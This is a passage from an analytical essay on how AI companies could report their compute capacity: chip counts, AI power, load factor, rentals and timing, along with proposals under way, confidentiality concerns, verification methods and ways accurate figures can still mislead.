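In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter. It estimated that at most 15 companies would exceed the thresholds for clusters or models, so the burden on the industry would have been small. Officials could have added up each company's large clusters and tracked the total each quarter. The total would have excluded chips in smaller clusters, and officials would have needed information about rentals to work out which developer was using each site.

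The reports were to be confidential, so the public would have learned nothing from them directly. The government soon lost access to the figures too, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department never finalized its proposal.

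## What reporting would make compute trends trackable

Suppose a company's power capacity grows from 10 GW to 13 GW in a year. Ordinary computing takes 7 GW at both dates, so AI capacity has doubled from 3 GW to 6 GW. If the company's AI chips also deliver 1.4 times as much computation per watt as before, its AI computing power is 2.8 times what it was (2 × 1.4). Someone who saw only the total power capacity would put growth at 30%.

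AI computing could also have stayed flat under the same total, if the extra 3 GW went to ordinary servers and the company kept its old accelerators. If AI kept its 30% share of power capacity, that share would rise to 3.9 GW, and AI computing would grow 1.8-fold.

The result is similar with real chips, for example if the original 3 GW of AI capacity runs Nvidia H100s and the new 3 GW runs GB200s. The table uses Epoch AI's power and performance figures and a PUE of 1.2.

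| Measure | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power capacity | 10 GW | 13 GW | 30% |
| Number of accelerators | 1.72 million | 2.92 million | 70% |
| AI power capacity | 3 GW | 6 GW | 100% |
| AI computing power (H100-equivalents) | 1.72 million | 4.75 million | 176% |

The company could accurately report any of the four growth rates in a press release. The factor of 1.4 is an average over old and new chips. A GB200 does 76% more computation per watt than an H100, but half of the AI capacity still runs H100s. If the new chips were only 40% better, AI computing power would have grown 2.4-fold.

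### Five figures that would be enough

An outsider could make this calculation for a real company with five figures.

| Figure | Error it removes | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in service, by type | Guessing the mix of chips | Nearly fourfold for Amazon's "every 14 seconds" |
| Operating AI power, with the boundary stated | Mixing AI with other computing, contracts with working sites, and site power with IT load | About 30% from the last of these alone |
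| Load factor | Guessing how hard the machines run | About a third when converting energy into capacity |
| Owned and rented capacity, listed separately | Counting the same chips more than once | Threefold at Abilene |
| The same date each quarter | Comparing companies at different times | About 26% for a three-month gap |

The chip counts matter most, because multiplying each count by the chip's published performance and adding the results gives the company's computing power. A count on a fixed date also excludes retired chips, whose number outsiders now have to estimate. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumed that AI servers last five years on average. Changing that to four years cut its projection of American data-centre electricity use in 2030 from 649 to 590 TWh.

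The power figure can be used to check the counts only if the company says what it measured. A gigawatt figure can mean IT load, site power or the grid connection the company has asked for. Smith and colleagues estimate that average use of that connection is only around 50%, so they convert their 649 TWh, an average draw of 74 GW, into 148 GW of grid connections.

A reported load factor would replace an assumption that has changed a lot. The Berkeley laboratory's previous study assumed that servers handling AI users' requests ran at 40% of their maximum computing intensity. After talking to industry experts, Smith and colleagues lowered this to a rate that reaches only 20% in 2030, and noted that nobody had verifiable data. With the number of servers unchanged, raising both that rate and idle servers' power draw from 20% to 30% added 133 TWh to the 2030 projection.

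For rentals, a company would need to report what it rents out as well as what it rents from others:

**capacity used = capacity owned − capacity rented out + capacity rented from others**

A company that owns 3 GW, rents out 1 GW and rents 0.5 GW from a supplier uses 2.5 GW.

The date matters because the stock of chips grows fast. Oracle's financial quarters end a month before its rivals', so at 2.5-fold growth a year its figures would be about 7% too low in comparison.

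### What current proposals would collect

Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) contains the proposal closest to these five figures. Companies would submit energy data to a repository, and an organisation that already anonymises and combines data for other industries would do the same with theirs for publication. The laboratory observed that almost no company reports electricity use alongside its computing capacity, typical server configurations and types of work. If the repository collected all of these, it could supply the AI power, the load factor and perhaps the chip types. But the combined data would not show whether Microsoft or Amazon was growing faster. Eighteen months later, Smith and colleagues still listed collecting data with the industry as a task for future research.

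On 23 June 2026 United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, which calls on AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land footprints, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). The initiative asks for none of the five figures, but it could still help establish the AI share, because Guterres asked each company for the full impact "of its systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *UN Unveils Proposal to Monitor AI's Environmental Impact* (2026). To answer that properly, a company would have to separate AI from its other computing. A few weeks later he asked for the footprint of companies' data centres, according to Axios, which companies could report without making that separation.

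Others have asked for the AI share directly. Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* (2025) argues that estimates will stay ambiguous until technology companies reveal what percentage of their energy goes to AI. In a March 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, senators requested data that included the energy use of AI servers compared with that of general cloud computing. That comparison would remove the biggest error in the 10-to-13 GW example, but it would not show the change in chips.

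Researchers who study how governments could oversee AI through its hardware want cloud providers to report on their largest users. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that providers keep records, as banks do, and report high-risk customers whose use exceeds a threshold that changes over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that AI companies report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs to the government. These reports would help most in tracking rented capacity, but they are meant for officials and would leave out smaller users.

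Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how such reports could work if the United States limited the computing that foreign cloud providers sell. Twice a year, a provider would calculate each large customer's total from its allocation and billing records:

**computation = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators**

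Like a model's training computation, this total would not show how many chips were used, since 100,000 accelerators at 40% utilisation do as much work as 50,000 of the same kind at 80%. The provider needs the number of accelerators to calculate the total, so reporting it too would take almost no extra work and would show the customer's capacity.

Standards bodies are mostly working on how to measure a model or a task. The G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) describes 13 efforts, none of which lists the number of accelerators a company runs as an indicator. The most relevant is P7100, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. It covers energy, water, carbon, materials and computing efficiency, and includes methods for separating AI from general computing on shared equipment. One of its indicators is operations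 per kilowatt-hour. Multiplying that by a company's AI electricity use would give the company's total AI computation, but a measurement standard does not require anyone to publish the result.

Other drafts are at an early stage or cover emissions. In June, ISO/IEC (2026), the joint work of two international standards organisations, began studying a working draft on AI and sustainable data centres. The same month, a study group at the ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, produced a draft method for counting data centres' greenhouse gas emissions. Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026) describes an effort to coordinate the three bodies' work. BSR, a network of companies working on sustainability, has a group for businesses that use AI. The group's planned work includes a first method for attributing energy use to AI.

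Some specialists would prefer a measure of work done per unit of energy. In 2024 Rich Kenny of the consulting firm Interact suggested tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) served per watt, according to Latitude Media. Jonathan Koomey, who studies data-centre energy use, doubted that companies would agree on a measure or share the data. Even if they did, the ratio would track efficiency rather than capacity, so a company that doubled its fleet by adding identical chips doing the same kind of work would report no change.

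### Reasons for secrecy and ways to meet them

Companies have good commercial reasons to withhold these figures. A developer's stock of accelerators limits how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve. A rival that saw the count every quarter could estimate when the developer would be ready for its next large training run, whether it had spare capacity for a price cut, and whether its in-house chip was failing. Companies that disclosed their figures would also be informing competitors that kept theirs private. Berkeley Lab acknowledges that companies often consider such details proprietary.

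Publishing chip counts after a delay would protect most of the information that is useful to a rival. If companies published each count six months late, past growth rates would still be exact, but the latest figure would be out of date. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the current stock would be about 1.6 times the published one. A forecaster who knew only that growth was between twofold and threefold a year could place the current stock at 1.4 to 1.7 times the published figure. The high end of that range is about 1.2 times the low end, compared with 1.5 times for Epoch AI's estimate for Meta.

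CoreWeave published both its chip counts and its power capacity in megawatts when it went public, so some firms evidently find disclosure acceptable. But CoreWeave sells computing, and having many chips helps it win customers. Google may lose more by revealing how many TPUs it has for its own models.

Site security is a separate concern, because a data centre that holds a leading AI model is a target for thieves and, in a conflict, for saboteurs. A public list of addresses, chips and power supplies would help an attacker choose where to do the most damage. Owners of planned sites have cited security and competitive advantage as reasons for concealing their locations, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid*.

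None of the five figures requires an address, so a company could publish totals for itself or for each large region. But outsiders could then no longer compare the report with permits and satellite images site by site, which is how they found that Colossus 2 had far less cooling than Musk's gigawatt claim required. Hiding the largest sites also protects less than it seems to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, notes that large data centres are visible from above and usually give off distinctive heat.

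Companies also keep figures private to get better terms. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft often build through subsidiaries that hide their presence. A landowner who knows the buyer is Amazon can ask for more, and a landlord who knows Microsoft is short of capacity can hold out for a higher rent. Similarly, if Nvidia knew that in-house chips made up only a tenth of a customer's fleet, the customer's threat to buy fewer GPUs would have little effect.

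Reporting ranges would hide some of this, but it would make growth rates much less precise. If a company reported 1.5–2 million H100-equivalents one year and 2–2.5 million the next, its growth could be anything from almost nothing to 67%. Rounding to two significant digits would preserve growth rates much better. For the company in the opening example, rounded totals of 1.7 million and 4.8 million would mean growth of between 2.7-fold and 2.9-fold. Reporting a single total in H100-equivalents would also hide how much the company buys from each supplier, but outsiders could not recalculate that total with a better measure, such as one that accounts for memory.

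The hardest objection to answer is that AI and other work run on the same equipment, so any figure for AI's share depends on the allocation rule a company chooses. Executives could face lawsuits over a number that no accounting standard defines, and readers might compare two companies whose rules differ widely.

A company could avoid choosing a rule by counting all its accelerators, and the power of the servers that contain them, regardless of what they are used for. This total would have the same errors as the chip-type rule described earlier, but if the mix of work stayed fairly stable, the errors would affect the total's growth rate less than its size. Companies that adopt P7100's method for shared equipment could add a second figure based on use.

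A trusted intermediary could address several of these objections. The EIA already collects confidential data from energy companies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation traces it to an office that Congress created in 1976, when energy supplies were restricted. A similar body could collect every company's chip counts and publish only the total. It would have data from both the owner and the renter of the chips in each rental, so it could remove double counting, which outsiders can't do today.

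Publishing only a combined total would give the public the industry's growth rate but no company's own trend. It would also protect the companies only partly, because there are so few of them. Google, which owns about 35% of the hyperscalers' AI computing power by Epoch AI's estimates, could subtract its own chips and learn what the other four have together. A leak of the individual figures would expose every company at once.

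As a reasonable compromise, each company could publish two rounded totals, AI power and H100-equivalents, after a six-month delay, and give the intermediary its chip types and rental contracts immediately. Companies may not volunteer even that much. Karthik Ramanna, a professor of business and public policy at Oxford, told Latitude Media that companies would not drive the push for rigorous carbon accounting. He compared the situation to the late 1920s, when businesses made up their own definitions of assets and revenue. Boris Gamazaychikov of Sustainable AI Group is more hopeful. He expects pressure from customers, such as consumer brands, to make companies more transparent. But those customers mostly need emissions figures for their own reports, so their pressure is less likely to produce chip counts.

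### Checking the figures

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing scheme has an independent technical way to verify the training computation that developers report. It also says the revoked US order showed that reporting by cloud providers is feasible. This overstates what the order showed, because the Commerce Department never put the reporting rule into effect.

Checking how many chips a company has is easier than checking what those chips computed. Three kinds of records could each confirm part of a company's report.

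| Check | What it can confirm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's sample of serial numbers | The listed chips exist | Chips left off the list |
| Utility meters | Electricity drawn from the grid | Chip types; power from on-site plants |
| Chip sellers' records | Chips the company bought | Resale, storage and retirement |

An auditor could check a company's list of chips by inspecting a random sample. If 1% of the listed chips did not exist, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, however large the fleet. Sampling works well for detecting exaggeration, but it would not reveal that a company had understated its capacity by leaving a building off the list.

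Inspectors can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that equipment works. They also favour a remote check that estimates where chips are from how long they take to respond to trusted servers nearby. A response also shows that a chip exists and is switched on.

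Falsifying a meter reading is much harder than misleading an inspector. If the company in the opening example reported 6 GW of operating AI site power and a load factor of 0.7, its AI sites should use about 37 TWh a year. If the meters showed 25 TWh, either the true load factor would be below 0.5 or some of the reported capacity would not be operating. But meter readings cannot show which chips a site holds.

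Sellers' records could settle that and reveal chips a company had left out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would use several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors to check that owners had declared all their chips. Sales are easiest to trace for Google's TPUs and for large direct orders, and harder to trace when chips pass through Nvidia's distributors to smaller resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald note that export records show cumulative shipments rather than what is in a building now.

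Proposals for checking treaties between rival governments go much further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that large providers report where their AI data centres are, and that inspections confirm the reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes sensors that record the power AI chips draw. If a declared job ran unusually slowly, or the chips used more power than it needed, the operator might be hiding other work. Such sensors would be excessive for a quarterly statistic. Checking chip lists against meter readings and purchase records would probably be enough, since a company would have to falsify all three consistently.

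Companies already accept outside checks on related figures. A firm called Apex independently verified the emissions data in AWS's Sustainability console, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*.

### Misleading with accurate numbers

A company could pass all these checks and still give a false impression. It could switch on a new cluster on the last day of the quarter, or let a large rental lapse that day and renew it the next morning. Reporting the quarter's average alongside the closing figure would expose both tricks.

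Loose definitions can make trends misleading. If a server runs at full power 20% of the time and draws 20% of its maximum when idle, its utilisation is 20%, but its load factor (average power as a share of maximum) is 36% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). A company that reported utilisation one year and load factor the next would appear to have made its machines much busier, even if nothing had changed. A rise in tokens per watt can also mislead, since a company could achieve it just by sending more questions to a smaller model.

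Companies could abuse the H100-equivalent in the same way. Many newer accelerators perform 4-bit operations about twice as fast as 8-bit ones. If the company in the opening example rated its GB200s by their 4-bit speed and its H100s by their 8-bit speed, its reported growth would rise from 2.8-fold to 4.5-fold with no additional chips. Readers could catch this if they knew the number of chips of each type, which is a strong reason to publish those counts, even if they come out later than the total.
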